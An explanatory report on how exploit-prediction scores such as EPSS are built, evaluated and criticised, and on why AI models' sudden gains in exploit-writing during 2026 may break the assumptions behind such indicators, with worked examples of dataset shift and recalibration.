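# Why risk indicators calibrated on past data may fail when AI capabilities jump

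## What is a risk indicator, and what does it assume about the future?

A risk indicator is a number that people regularly compute from observations to judge how likely or how large a future harm is. Banks use credit scores to judge which borrowers will default. Hospitals score pulse and blood pressure to judge which patients may get worse overnight. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each publicly known software flaw a daily probability that someone will attack it within 30 days. More than 120 vendors build EPSS into their products, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. Most indicators are based on past cases. Analysts look at which borrowers defaulted or which flaws attracted attacks, work out what set them apart, and apply the pattern to cases whose outcome is not yet known.

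This works for as long as the pattern lasts. In security, there is now reason to doubt that it will, because during 2026 AI systems became able to do in hours, for a few thousand dollars, work that had taken scarce experts days or weeks. To judge whether an indicator built before such a change is still useful after it, we need some vocabulary from both software attacks and statistics.

### Flaws, fixes and attacks

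A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, such as handing over data or running a stranger's code. A patch is the developer's fix, and each machine stays exposed until its operator installs it. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. It goes further than a proof of concept, which shows only that a bug is reachable, not that an attacker could use it to do harm (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*).

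The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities is called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and a single entry is also called "a CVE". According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, the catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) counts more than 29,000 new entries in 2023 and more than 40,000 in 2024. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive to federal agencies, contrasts KEV with the National Vulnerability Database, which covers every publicly known flaw that has a CVE identifier. A flaw missing from KEV may still have been attacked, since attacks can go unnoticed.

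In this report, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is public. An n-day is one they exploit after it has been disclosed and patched, on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the same definition of a zero-day in its report on zero-day attacks in 2025. *Project Glasswing* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, applies the term to any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. The choice of definition affects any count, because a laboratory can find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks by Anthropic's definition, but none of them is a zero-day by Google's until somebody attacks with it.

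### Fitting a rule to past cases

Suppose an analyst wants to forecast which vulnerabilities attackers will use. She collects past cases, say every CVE published in 2023 and 2024. For each one she records the inputs, meaning facts available on the day of scoring: the type of flaw, the product it affects, and whether exploit code is already circulating. She also records the outcome, meaning whether anyone attacked the flaw within the following 30 days. She then uses a statistical procedure to find the rule that turns the inputs into probabilities as close as possible to the recorded outcomes. The rule may be a weighted sum with a handful of weights or a large collection of decision trees, but the difference doesn't matter here.

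A flexible rule can memorise the cases used to fit it, so that it does very well on them and badly on new ones. To catch this, analysts usually set some cases aside before fitting, perhaps a fifth chosen at random, and test the finished rule on these held-out cases.

What should the test measure? Plain accuracy is a poor choice, because of the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens. Mertens puts the share of CVEs that attackers exploit at about 5 to 7%. Someone who predicted "no attack" for every CVE would therefore be right at least 93% of the time while being of no use to anybody. (The figure comes without a time window. The share that attackers use in any particular 30 days can only be the same or smaller.)

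Calibration and ranking power are more informative properties. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happens. Ranking power is how well a score places cases that turn out harmful above those that don't, regardless of the probabilities it assigns. A score can have either property without the other. The table gives an invented example in which attackers use two of ten vulnerabilities, a base rate of 20%.

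| Vulnerability | Attacked within 30 days? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | 90% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 to 5 | no | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 | no | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Score A ranks the flaws perfectly, since it puts both attacked flaws above all the others, but it is very badly calibrated. It gives eight flaws a 60% chance of attack, yet attackers used none of them, and its probabilities add up to 6.6 expected attacks when there were two. Score B gives every flaw a 20% chance, and attackers used exactly 20% of them, so it is perfectly calibrated on these cases but doesn't help anyone decide what to fix first. Score C does fairly well at both ranking and calibration. Attackers used two of the five flaws it puts at 40%, which is 40% of them, and none of the five it puts at 0%.

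Ranking power has a convenient measure. Take every pair made of one attacked and one unattacked flaw, and count how often the attacked one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Score A wins all 16, for a value of 1. Score B ties every time, for 0.5, which is also what guessing would give on average. Score C wins 10 pairs and ties 6, for 13/16, or about 0.81. Statisticians know this quantity as the area under the ROC curve. (Ten cases are of course far too few to judge a real score, because one attack more or less would change everything.)

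Which property matters depends on the decision. A security team that can install fifty patches a week mostly needs the right fifty at the top of the list, so it could use Score A. An insurer setting a premium needs accurate probabilities, as does a company whose policy is to fix everything above 10%. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking, because anyone who learned that Score A's 60% really means 0% could relabel it. But relabelling requires outcomes from the period in which the score will be used, and nobody has those yet just after a sudden change.

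### The assumption that the relation will persist

Write x for a vulnerability's inputs and y for its outcome, with y = 1 for an attack. Fitting produces an estimate of P_past(y = 1 | x), the proportion of past cases with inputs x that ended in an attack. Someone who applies the rule next year needs P_future(y = 1 | x), the same proportion among next year's cases. The fitting procedure supplies no link between these quantities. The user supplies it, usually without saying so, by assuming that

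P_future(y = 1 | x) = P_past(y = 1 | x).

This is weaker than assuming that nothing changes. The number of new vulnerabilities may double, or a dangerous type may become more common, and the probabilities will still be right as long as flaws with the same inputs are attacked as often as before. They become wrong when the same inputs correspond to a different likelihood of attack. One input, for example, is "no exploit code is circulating". *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how long attackers used to need after a patch appeared. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. In those years, the absence of exploit code was reassuring for a few weeks. If an attacker can have an exploit written by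 the evening, the same input is much less reassuring.

A regime is a period in which the relation between an indicator's inputs and the outcome stays roughly the same. A structural break is a change in that relation, or in the average level of a series, at some date. The definition includes average levels because some indicators, such as a forecast of next year's CVE count from earlier years' counts, have no inputs beyond their own history.

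An indicator's ranking power can rise even as its probabilities become wrong. Suppose that a month after the first ten vulnerabilities, ten new ones arrive with the same inputs and therefore the same scores, but attackers have better tools and now use four of the five that Score C puts at 40%, and none of the others. The observed frequency in that group is 80%, twice what Score C predicted. There are now 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one used and one unused vulnerability, of which Score C wins 20 and ties 4. Its ranking power is therefore 22/24, or about 0.92, up from 0.81 the month before, so someone tracking only ranking power would see an improvement and miss the failure.

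The analyst could not have foreseen this from her held-out cases. Two futures could share the same history up to the end of 2025, with the old relation continuing in one and breaking the following April in the other. In December 2025 she would have the same data in both, fit the same rule, and get the same result on the held-out cases, so she cannot use that result to predict which future will occur. More data from the same years would not help either, because it would only let her estimate the old relation more precisely.

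A stricter design fits the rule on earlier cases, such as those from 2023, and tests it on later ones, such as those from 2024. This is a better test because it can expose a break that fell between those years. But if the rule keeps passing in years when little changed, that is evidence only that it works in such years. How much this should reassure anyone depends on whether the next year will be similar, which the tests cannot establish.

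### The capability jump of 2026

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and quick compared with the period that supplied an indicator's data. The jump that made the question urgent became public on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it chose not to release generally. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, then leaving it to work. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and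 2025. It selected 40 as promising and wrote successful exploits for more than half of those. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. By Anthropic's account, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering. It had not been trained specifically for this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They call the preceding twenty years a "relatively stable security equilibrium", which in the terms above means a long regime that may be ending.

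Anthropic has an interest in its model seeming powerful, so outside evidence is useful. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's own results, the model achieved no remote exploits after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, because the layers of defence held. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports some sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is evidence against Anthropic's model being uniquely dangerous, but it should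 not reassure anyone using an old indicator, because it means two companies have models with similar abilities.

By November the ability had spread further. OpenAI ran an automated pipeline for 30 hours and obtained 948 working Linux exploits for $1.2 million, roughly $1,300 each, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). These were again local exploits, which give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Real attackers had begun to automate as well. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google's analysts found a system on an exposed server that compared web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for the likely flaw and ran it with no human involved. The server also held data from victims. Two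 months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline in use.

Advances in AI have already weakened the basis for some older risk indicators. Microsoft publishes ratings of how likely the flaws it patches are to be exploited, and Xiao and colleagues compared these ratings with what Mythos Preview could do against 21 Windows flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of them "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. The model produced a working crash for 13 of those 14 and for 5 of the other 7, so there is no sign that the low-rated flaws were harder for it. It gained full control of the machine through one flaw rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues describe the ratings as "calibrated to human researchers". However, they tested what a model can do in a laboratory, while the ratings concern what attackers will do, and attackers may ignore a flaw that a model can trigger.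 The ratings could still be right about attacks, but the difficulty of exploiting a flaw is now a much weaker reason to expect that.

The speed of AI progress has also been hard to extrapolate. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, which would be hard to determine from two new data points.

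Also in April 2026, Anthropic published a guide for security teams. In a passage O'Reilly quotes, it advised them to patch everything in the KEV catalogue and then "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest." Anthropic was thus recommending an indicator trained on past attacks, although its own model had unsettled the old equilibrium.

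## How does the exploit-prediction system turn past attacks into a forecast?

EPSS, the indicator Anthropic recommended, grew out of research by the data scientist Jay Jacobs and several colleagues. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free and hosts a working group that discusses the design. Jacobs's company, Empirical Security, now trains and runs the model. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes a routine much like the imaginary analyst's in the previous section, except that the developers apply the fitted model to the latest facts every day. Each step involves choices that made sense for the attackers of the time.

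### What counts as an attack

The evidence of attacks comes from sensors run by partners such as the security firms Fortinet and GreyNoise. These sensors are intrusion detection systems, which inspect traffic for signs of attack, and honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Most rely on signatures, which are patterns written in advance to recognise attempts to exploit a particular flaw. When traffic matches the signature for a CVE, the developers record exploitation activity for that CVE on that day.

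In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, the paper on version 3, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) count every recorded exploitation attempt, even if it failed or the targeted machine did not have the flaw. They cannot separate researchers' probes from criminals' attacks, though they believe the probes are a small share. Their data run from July 2016 to December 2022 and contain 6.4 million records, each listing a CVE and a date. The records cover 12,243 different CVEs, or 6.4% of all those published by then.

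An EPSS score of 20% means a 20% chance that at least one partner's sensor will detect a recognisable attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. The chance that a particular company will be attacked is usually far lower. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), by Cyentia Institute, the research firm that used to run EPSS, found that half of all exploited CVEs never reached more than 0.02% of the organisations observed. In a typical month, the sensors detected no activity for 30 to 40% of previously exploited CVEs, which is why the developers want a date for every attempt and not just a list of exploited flaws.

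### The inputs

EPSS covers every published CVE, more than 318,000 of them by June 2026. For each one, version 3 used 1,477 inputs.

| Inputs in version 3 | Number |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Concepts in the description, such as "code execution" | 147 |
| References attached to the catalogue entry | 17 |
| Components of the CVSS severity score | 15 |
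| Presence in attack tools and scanners | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
| Presence on public lists, including KEV | 3 |
| Mentions on Twitter over 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 |
| Age in days | 1 |

(CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates how severe a flaw is from properties such as whether the attacker needs an account on the machine.)

Published exploit code supplies only three inputs, but Jacobs and colleagues found that it contributed more to the scores than any other family of inputs. The most influential single input was the number of references in a flaw's catalogue entry, a rough measure of how much attention the flaw has received. The exploit code comes from two public archives, Exploit-DB and GitHub, and from Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. By 2022 GitHub was the main source of new code, with 1,591 exploits that year against 196 and 94 from the other two.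 Anyone can post code on GitHub, and *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, objects that EPSS relies on the existence of exploit code without a check that it works.

EPSS uses KEV listings as an input, even though the catalogue is itself a record of attacks. FIRST explains that a listing has a single date and always concerns the past, while EPSS forecasts exploitation over the following 30 days. A listing could raise or lower later exploitation, since it may draw more attackers to the flaw or prompt defenders to fix it.

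Recent attacks on a flaw do not affect its daily EPSS score, because the developers use the sensor data only to fit the model. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Some partners sell their attack data, and a public score that moved with the data would reveal part of it. Also, when a sensor records no attacks, there may have been none, or they may have gone unnoticed. When the developers tried adding recent attacks as an input, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack. FIRST calls EPSS "pre-threat intel" and advises users who have evidence of real attacks to follow that evidence and ignore the score.

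### From inputs to a probability

Version 1 was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, used 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers had exploited 3.7% within a year. They chose 16 inputs and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each property of a flaw a fixed number of points, adds the points to get a total z, and converts z into a probability:

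p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For a Microsoft flaw that lets a remote attacker run code and has three references, the score starts at −6.18. It gains 2.44 because the product is Microsoft's, 0.57 for code execution, 0.23 for remote access, and 1.01 × ln(1 + 3) = 1.40 for the references. The total is −1.54, so the probability of exploitation within 12 months is about 18%. If someone publishes proof-of-concept code, the total rises by 1.50 and the probability to 49%. If someone also builds the exploit into an attack toolkit, the total rises by another 2.00 and the probability to 88%. The flaw is the same in all three cases, and most of the final score comes from what other people have published about it.

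In this formula, exploit code adds the same number of points for every flaw. Since version 2, the developers have used gradient-boosted trees, which are more flexible. A decision tree sorts flaws through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and assigns a value to each resulting group. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each chosen to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their values. Exploit code can then count for more in some flaws than in others. The drawback is that people can no longer read the reasons for a score off a list of 16 numbers.

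Neural networks and language models have not done better so far in the developers' own tests. A neural network did slightly worse than the trees in 2023. In Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*, language models also did worse than EPSS when estimating the same 30-day probability for a sample of 50,000 CVEs.

Jacobs and colleagues tried fitting the model on six months, one year, two years and three years of past data. One year worked best, though the differences were small. They fitted the final model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, scored all CVEs as they stood on 1 December 2022, and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days. The test data therefore came only a month after the data used to fit the model.

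Jacobs and colleagues also checked calibration. A plot of predicted against observed frequencies lay close to the ideal line, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for none), was 0.0162. They call this very low, but a low score is easier to get when attacks are rare. Sensors detected attacks on almost 8,000 of 192,035 CVEs that month, or about 4.2%, and giving every CVE a score of 4.2% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.04. EPSS cut that by roughly 60%, which is a substantial improvement but far from perfect. The plot is better evidence of calibration, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates attacked CVEs from the rest.

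Version 5 has a refined calibration step, which converts the model's raw output into probabilities that match observed frequencies. Empirical Security has not said how this step works, but calibration generally relabels scores in the way that would have repaired Score A in the previous section. Some vendors then adjust the published score using their own information. Empirical Security's *Risk Model Slop* points out that the adjusted score is no longer a probability unless the vendor recalibrates it.

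Once the model is fitted, only its inputs change from day to day until the developers replace it. A flaw's score can therefore change because of new events, such as the release of exploit code, or because of a new model. In the score history on cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, the flaw's score rises from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 started. The new model probably caused the change, but anyone charting the score as a risk indicator would have seen an apparent rise in danger of about eighteenfold overnight.

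### Measuring success

Security teams use EPSS mostly to decide what to fix first, so the developers judge it by the to-fix lists it produces. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that are on the list. Efficiency is the share of the list that attackers exploit. (Statisticians call these recall and precision.)

In FIRST's example from October 2023, 139,473 CVEs had a CVSS score, and sensors detected attacks on 3,852 of them during the month. A team that fixed every CVE with an EPSS score of at least 10% would have had 3,735 on its list, and attackers used 2,435 of those.

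- Coverage = 2,435 / 3,852 = 63.2%
- Efficiency = 2,435 / 3,735 = 65.2%

The team would have missed 1,417 attacked flaws and fixed 1,300 that nobody attacked that month. If it had instead followed the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS severity of 7 or more, its coverage would have been higher, at 82.2%, but it would have had to fix 80,024 flaws, with an efficiency of only 4%. Few teams can do that much work. CVSS is a weak benchmark here because it measures severity and was never a forecast of attacks, but many organisations do use it to decide what to fix.

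Coverage and efficiency change with the threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, analysts can compute both measures for every list length, starting from the top of the ranking, and plot one against the other. The area under this precision-recall curve is approximately the average efficiency of the lists that end at each exploited flaw. For example, if attackers exploit two of ten flaws and the model ranks them first and fourth, the efficiencies are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a random ranking scores about the base rate, because a random list of any length contains, on average, the same proportion of exploited flaws as the whole catalogue.

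This is almost certainly the measure behind the developers' headline result for version 5. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, version 4 scored 0.514 on 4 May 2026 and version 5 scored 0.633 on the same data, an improvement of 23%. The announcement does not name the measure. It does say that a random guess would score around 0.025, which rules out the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. It also fits the base rate of about 1 in 40 that Empirical Security (2026) gave in its press release, and Jacobs and colleagues used the precision-recall area in 2023. (The press release describes 1 in 40 as the share of vulnerabilities "ever exploited". Cyentia Institute put that share at about 6%, so 1 in 40 is more plausibly the share attacked during the test period.)

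| Version | First scores | Main changes | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 inputs, logistic regression, attacks within 12 months | 0.300 (December 2022) |
| 2 | February 2022 | 1,164 inputs, boosted trees, attacks within 30 days | 0.429 (December 2022) |
| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 inputs, attack data from more partners | 0.779 (December 2022) |
| 4 | March 2025 | Malware and endpoint detections in the attack data, mentions on the web | 0.514 (May 2026) |
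| 5 | June 2026 | Refined calibration, better recognition of exploit code | 0.633 (May 2026) |

In the last column, only figures from the same date are comparable. The drop from 0.779 to 0.514 is not evidence that EPSS got worse, because the base rate was lower in 2026 and the developers had changed what counts as an attack.

Some of the 23% may come from fresher data and not from a better design. Version 4 was more than a year old when it was compared with the new version 5, and models of this kind lose accuracy as they age. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* says that version 3 had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over its two years. The test can also include at most about five weeks of attacks from after the announcement of Mythos Preview, because the press release came out on 13 May, too soon for a full 30-day outcome period after 4 May. The test is good evidence that version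 5 ranks flaws better than version 4 did under conditions close to the old ones.

### What the design takes for granted

For the scores to be useful, several things have to be true of attackers and defenders as well as of the statistics.

EPSS can learn only from attacks that leave traces its sensors recognise. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see an attack for which nobody has written a signature, and that their sensors are biased towards attacks arriving over a network at internet-facing machines. The sensors mostly miss attacks on medical devices, industrial equipment and cars. In a post for CERT/CC (2022), a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities, Jonathan Spring estimated that only about 10% of CVEs have a signature. Since 6.4% of CVEs have recorded attacks, this would mean that well over half of the flaws with a signature had shown activity at some time,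 while those without one could not show any. People write signatures for the flaws they expect attackers to use, so attack rates would differ between the two groups anyway. Still, EPSS may partly be predicting which flaws get a signature. Version 4 reduced the problem by adding detections of malware and of attacks on individual machines.

EPSS also cannot score a flaw until it has a CVE entry. Cyentia Institute found that 8% of exploited CVEs came under attack before publication. Most of these flaws had a reserved identifier and enough public information for attackers to work with, so they were not true zero-days. This gap may be growing. According to Empirical Security's *Research* page, at least 1,983 CVE identifiers were in public use without an entry in the catalogue on 5 October 2026. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) examined all 245 flaws added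 to KEV in 2025 and found that only about 83% had an EPSS score when a defender would have had to decide, so a better model would not have helped with the other 40 or so.

The model uses exploit code as a signal, on the assumption that such code usually becomes public before attacks become widespread. That assumption was reasonable while many attackers waited for someone else to write the exploit. When an attacker writes one and keeps it private, no code appears on GitHub to raise the vulnerability's score.

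The working group chose a 30-day horizon for version 2 because it matches many companies' patching cycle. But a 30-day probability is the same whether the attack is likely tomorrow or in four weeks. In Cyentia Institute's data, 40% of exploited CVEs had come under attack within a month of publication. If the typical delay between publication and attack shrinks from weeks to hours, the probability can stay calibrated and still come too late for a team that patches once a month.

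Finally, retraining has to keep up with attackers. When version 3 was current, FIRST wrote that it expected to update the model at least twice a year and hoped to update it quarterly. Version 4 came 24 months after version 3, and version 5 came 15 months after that. The training period adds further delay. Empirical Security says that it trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", but if the developers still use 12 months of data, at most about one month of it can come from after April 2026, and the rest describes attackers without such tools.

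### Criticisms and replies

Spring belonged to the EPSS working group when he wrote his post. His main complaint was that even its members could not see the code or the data, which only a handful of people could access. The group had no formal oversight of the model, and the scores could disappear if a few key people or data suppliers withdrew. He also thought the phrase "exploited in the wild" was misleading. As far as he could tell, it meant an intrusion detection signature had triggered at a customer of Fortinet or AlienVault, the two data suppliers he named. He guessed that these customers were mostly ordinary mid-sized offices in North America, and advised other organisations to test EPSS in their own environment before relying on it.

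FIRST replies that some commercial partners supplied their data on condition that it stay private, and that its first aim is to produce accurate scores and publish them openly. The developers have partly answered the criticism about provenance by adding data suppliers. According to Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, there were seven by 2023, including Cisco and F5. CERT/CC has also become more favourable. Its *EPSS → SSVC Intro* now calls EPSS a potentially "valuable input" to CERT/CC's own method for prioritising vulnerabilities.

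This opacity still limits what the published results can prove. The same partners' sensors supply both the attacks used to fit the model and those used to test it. If attackers shift to methods that these sensors miss, their attacks will count as non-attacks in both fitting and testing, and the test results may look as good as before. Outsiders can download the daily scores and compare them with other records of attacks, but they cannot repeat the developers' tests.

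Another complaint about EPSS is that it gives low scores to many flaws in KEV, the obvious outside record to compare it with. Jacobs answers in the Cyentia Institute post that the two measure different things. CISA's staff decide once, by hand, that somebody has exploited a flaw, whereas EPSS estimates whether sensors will detect attempts in the coming month. The data support him, since in December 2022 the sensors detected activity for only 53% of the flaws in KEV. Spring also thought the mismatch did not show that either source was wrong.

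But by 2024 the sensors had detected attacks on only 705 of the 1,117 flaws then in KEV, so they had seen no attacks on more than a third of the flaws that CISA considered exploited. Jacobs notes that the low scorers in KEV are more likely to need local access or existing privileges, or to lack published exploit code. Intruders use flaws that need such access after getting in, and the 948 Linux exploits that OpenAI's pipeline produced in November were of this local kind. EPSS forecasts broad, visible, mostly network-based attacks, so an organisation that mainly fears a patient intruder needs other evidence.

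In the most recent criticism, *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Netzer (2026) concludes that EPSS mostly reacts to attention and should not serve as an early warning. Netzer examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026. The median movement in the EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it. All 22 scores rose on the second day after listing, and that day accounted for 54% of all movement in the data. At least 8 of the 22 flaws were already under attack before CISA listed them. The score rose early in only one clear case, a flaw in HPE's OneView software, and by then exploit code and heavy media coverage were already public.

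Readers have good reasons to discount the figure of 121. Netzer works for Nucleus, which sells a competing threat rating, and does not explain how the company picked its 22 cases. The ratio will be enormous whenever a score barely moves beforehand, even if the later rise is small. A KEV listing is also one of the model's inputs, so one would expect a jump two days later, once the system has processed the listing. Finally, a study of only those flaws that ended up in KEV cannot measure how often EPSS gave timely high scores to the thousands of exploited flaws that CISA never listed.

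Even so, for most of the flaws in this sample, someone waiting for the score to rise would have acted only after CISA had announced the attacks. Netzer accepts that the developers never designed EPSS as an alarm, which is consistent with FIRST's advice to let known exploitation override the score. A team with a long backlog can still use EPSS to decide where to start, but it should not treat a low and steady score as a sign that attacks have not begun.

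## In what ways can a capability jump break a predictor?

Better attack tools can make an indicator such as EPSS fail in several ways. Each failure needs its own fix, and fixing one can make another worse.

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem dataset shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in the data behind a model and the one in the cases where people use it. The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the frequency of every combination of inputs x and outcome y. It factors in two ways:

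P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y).

Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes and which stays the same. They name these classes inconsistently, so plain descriptions are safer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found papers that define "covariate shift" in contradictory ways, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while other authors use it only for a change in P(y | x).

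In an invented example, exploit code is public for 100 of 1,000 flaws, and attackers use 20% of those 100 within 30 days. The other 900 have no public code, and attackers use 0.5% of them in the same period. On average, that makes 20 + 4.5 = 24.5 attacked flaws, a base rate of 2.45%, close to the 1 in 40 that Empirical Security gave for EPSS. A calibrated score based only on whether exploit code is public gives 20% to each flaw in the first group and 0.5% to each in the second. A team that fixes the first 100 covers 20 / 24.5, or 82%, of the attacked flaws.

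### The mix of cases changes

Suppose people start publishing exploit code for twice as many flaws, so that 200 of the 1,000 have it. Attackers still use 20% of the flaws with code and 0.5% of those without, so P(x) has changed but P(y | x) has not. The scores now add up to 44 expected attacks, and about 44 happen. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, calls this kind of shift "rather benign" because the model needs no change. But if the security team can still fix only 100 flaws, its coverage falls to 20 / 44, or 45%. The team can at least see the extra work coming, because more flaws get high scores.

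A predictor can fail when new cases are unlike any in its data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes shifts towards cases like those a model has already been trained on from "expansionary" shifts, which bring combinations of inputs that never occurred before. In version 3 of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues gave a vendor its own input only if it had at least ten CVEs. When a new company's AI product suddenly becomes popular, the model has no input for that vendor and has to score the product's flaws from their other properties.

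If the new mix contains only familiar cases, an analyst can work out in advance how well the model will do on it by weighting each past case by P_new(x) / P_old(x). In the example, flaws with code get a weight of 2 and the others about 0.89. Weighting can't help with a kind of flaw that has no past cases. Recalibration doesn't help either, because it treats all flaws with the same score alike, whether or not the past data includes their kind. Retraining helps, but only after attackers have used enough of the new flaws for the model to learn from.

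### The base rate changes

Now suppose attackers can handle three times as many flaws as before but choose them in the same way. More flaws are attacked, but the mix of properties among attacked flaws stays the same, as does the mix among unattacked ones. P(y) therefore changes while P(x | y) does not.

This case has an exact repair. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule reads

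P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)].

The first factor on the right measures how typical the inputs are of attacked flaws, and by assumption it stays the same. Only the second factor, the base-rate odds, changes. Therefore

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

If the base rate rises from 1% to 3%, the base-rate odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, a factor of 3.06. A score of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 0.340, which is a probability of 0.340 / 1.340, or about 25%.

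| Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |

Multiplying all the odds by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so a team that needs only the ranking can keep using the old scores. But a team that fixes everything above 10% would have to lower its threshold to 3.5%.

In a logistic regression such as version 1 of EPSS, the correction adds ln(3.06) = 1.12 to the total. The starting value would rise from −6.18 to −5.06, and the points for each property would stay the same.

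Something similar has happened in medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its score for ranking patients by risk stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. The model therefore remained useful for ranking patients, but by the end a hospital that used it to tell patients their risk would have overstated that risk almost threefold on average.

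The formula needs the new base rate, which nobody knows just after a jump. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate it from new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. They correct the scores using a guess at the base rate, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a model trained on equal numbers of cases from two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their estimate averaged 14.7%. Even so, correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they used the true base rate.

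However, the method assumes that P(x | y) has stayed the same, and the new cases cannot confirm that. Suppose the share of flaws with public exploit code in the 1,000-flaw example rises from 10% to 13%. A rise in the base rate to 6.5%, or 65 expected attacks, would produce exactly this change, because attacked flaws are much more likely to have public code. But people may simply be publishing more code, in which case the old scores are still right and the expected number of attacks is about 30. As *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out, data without outcomes cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

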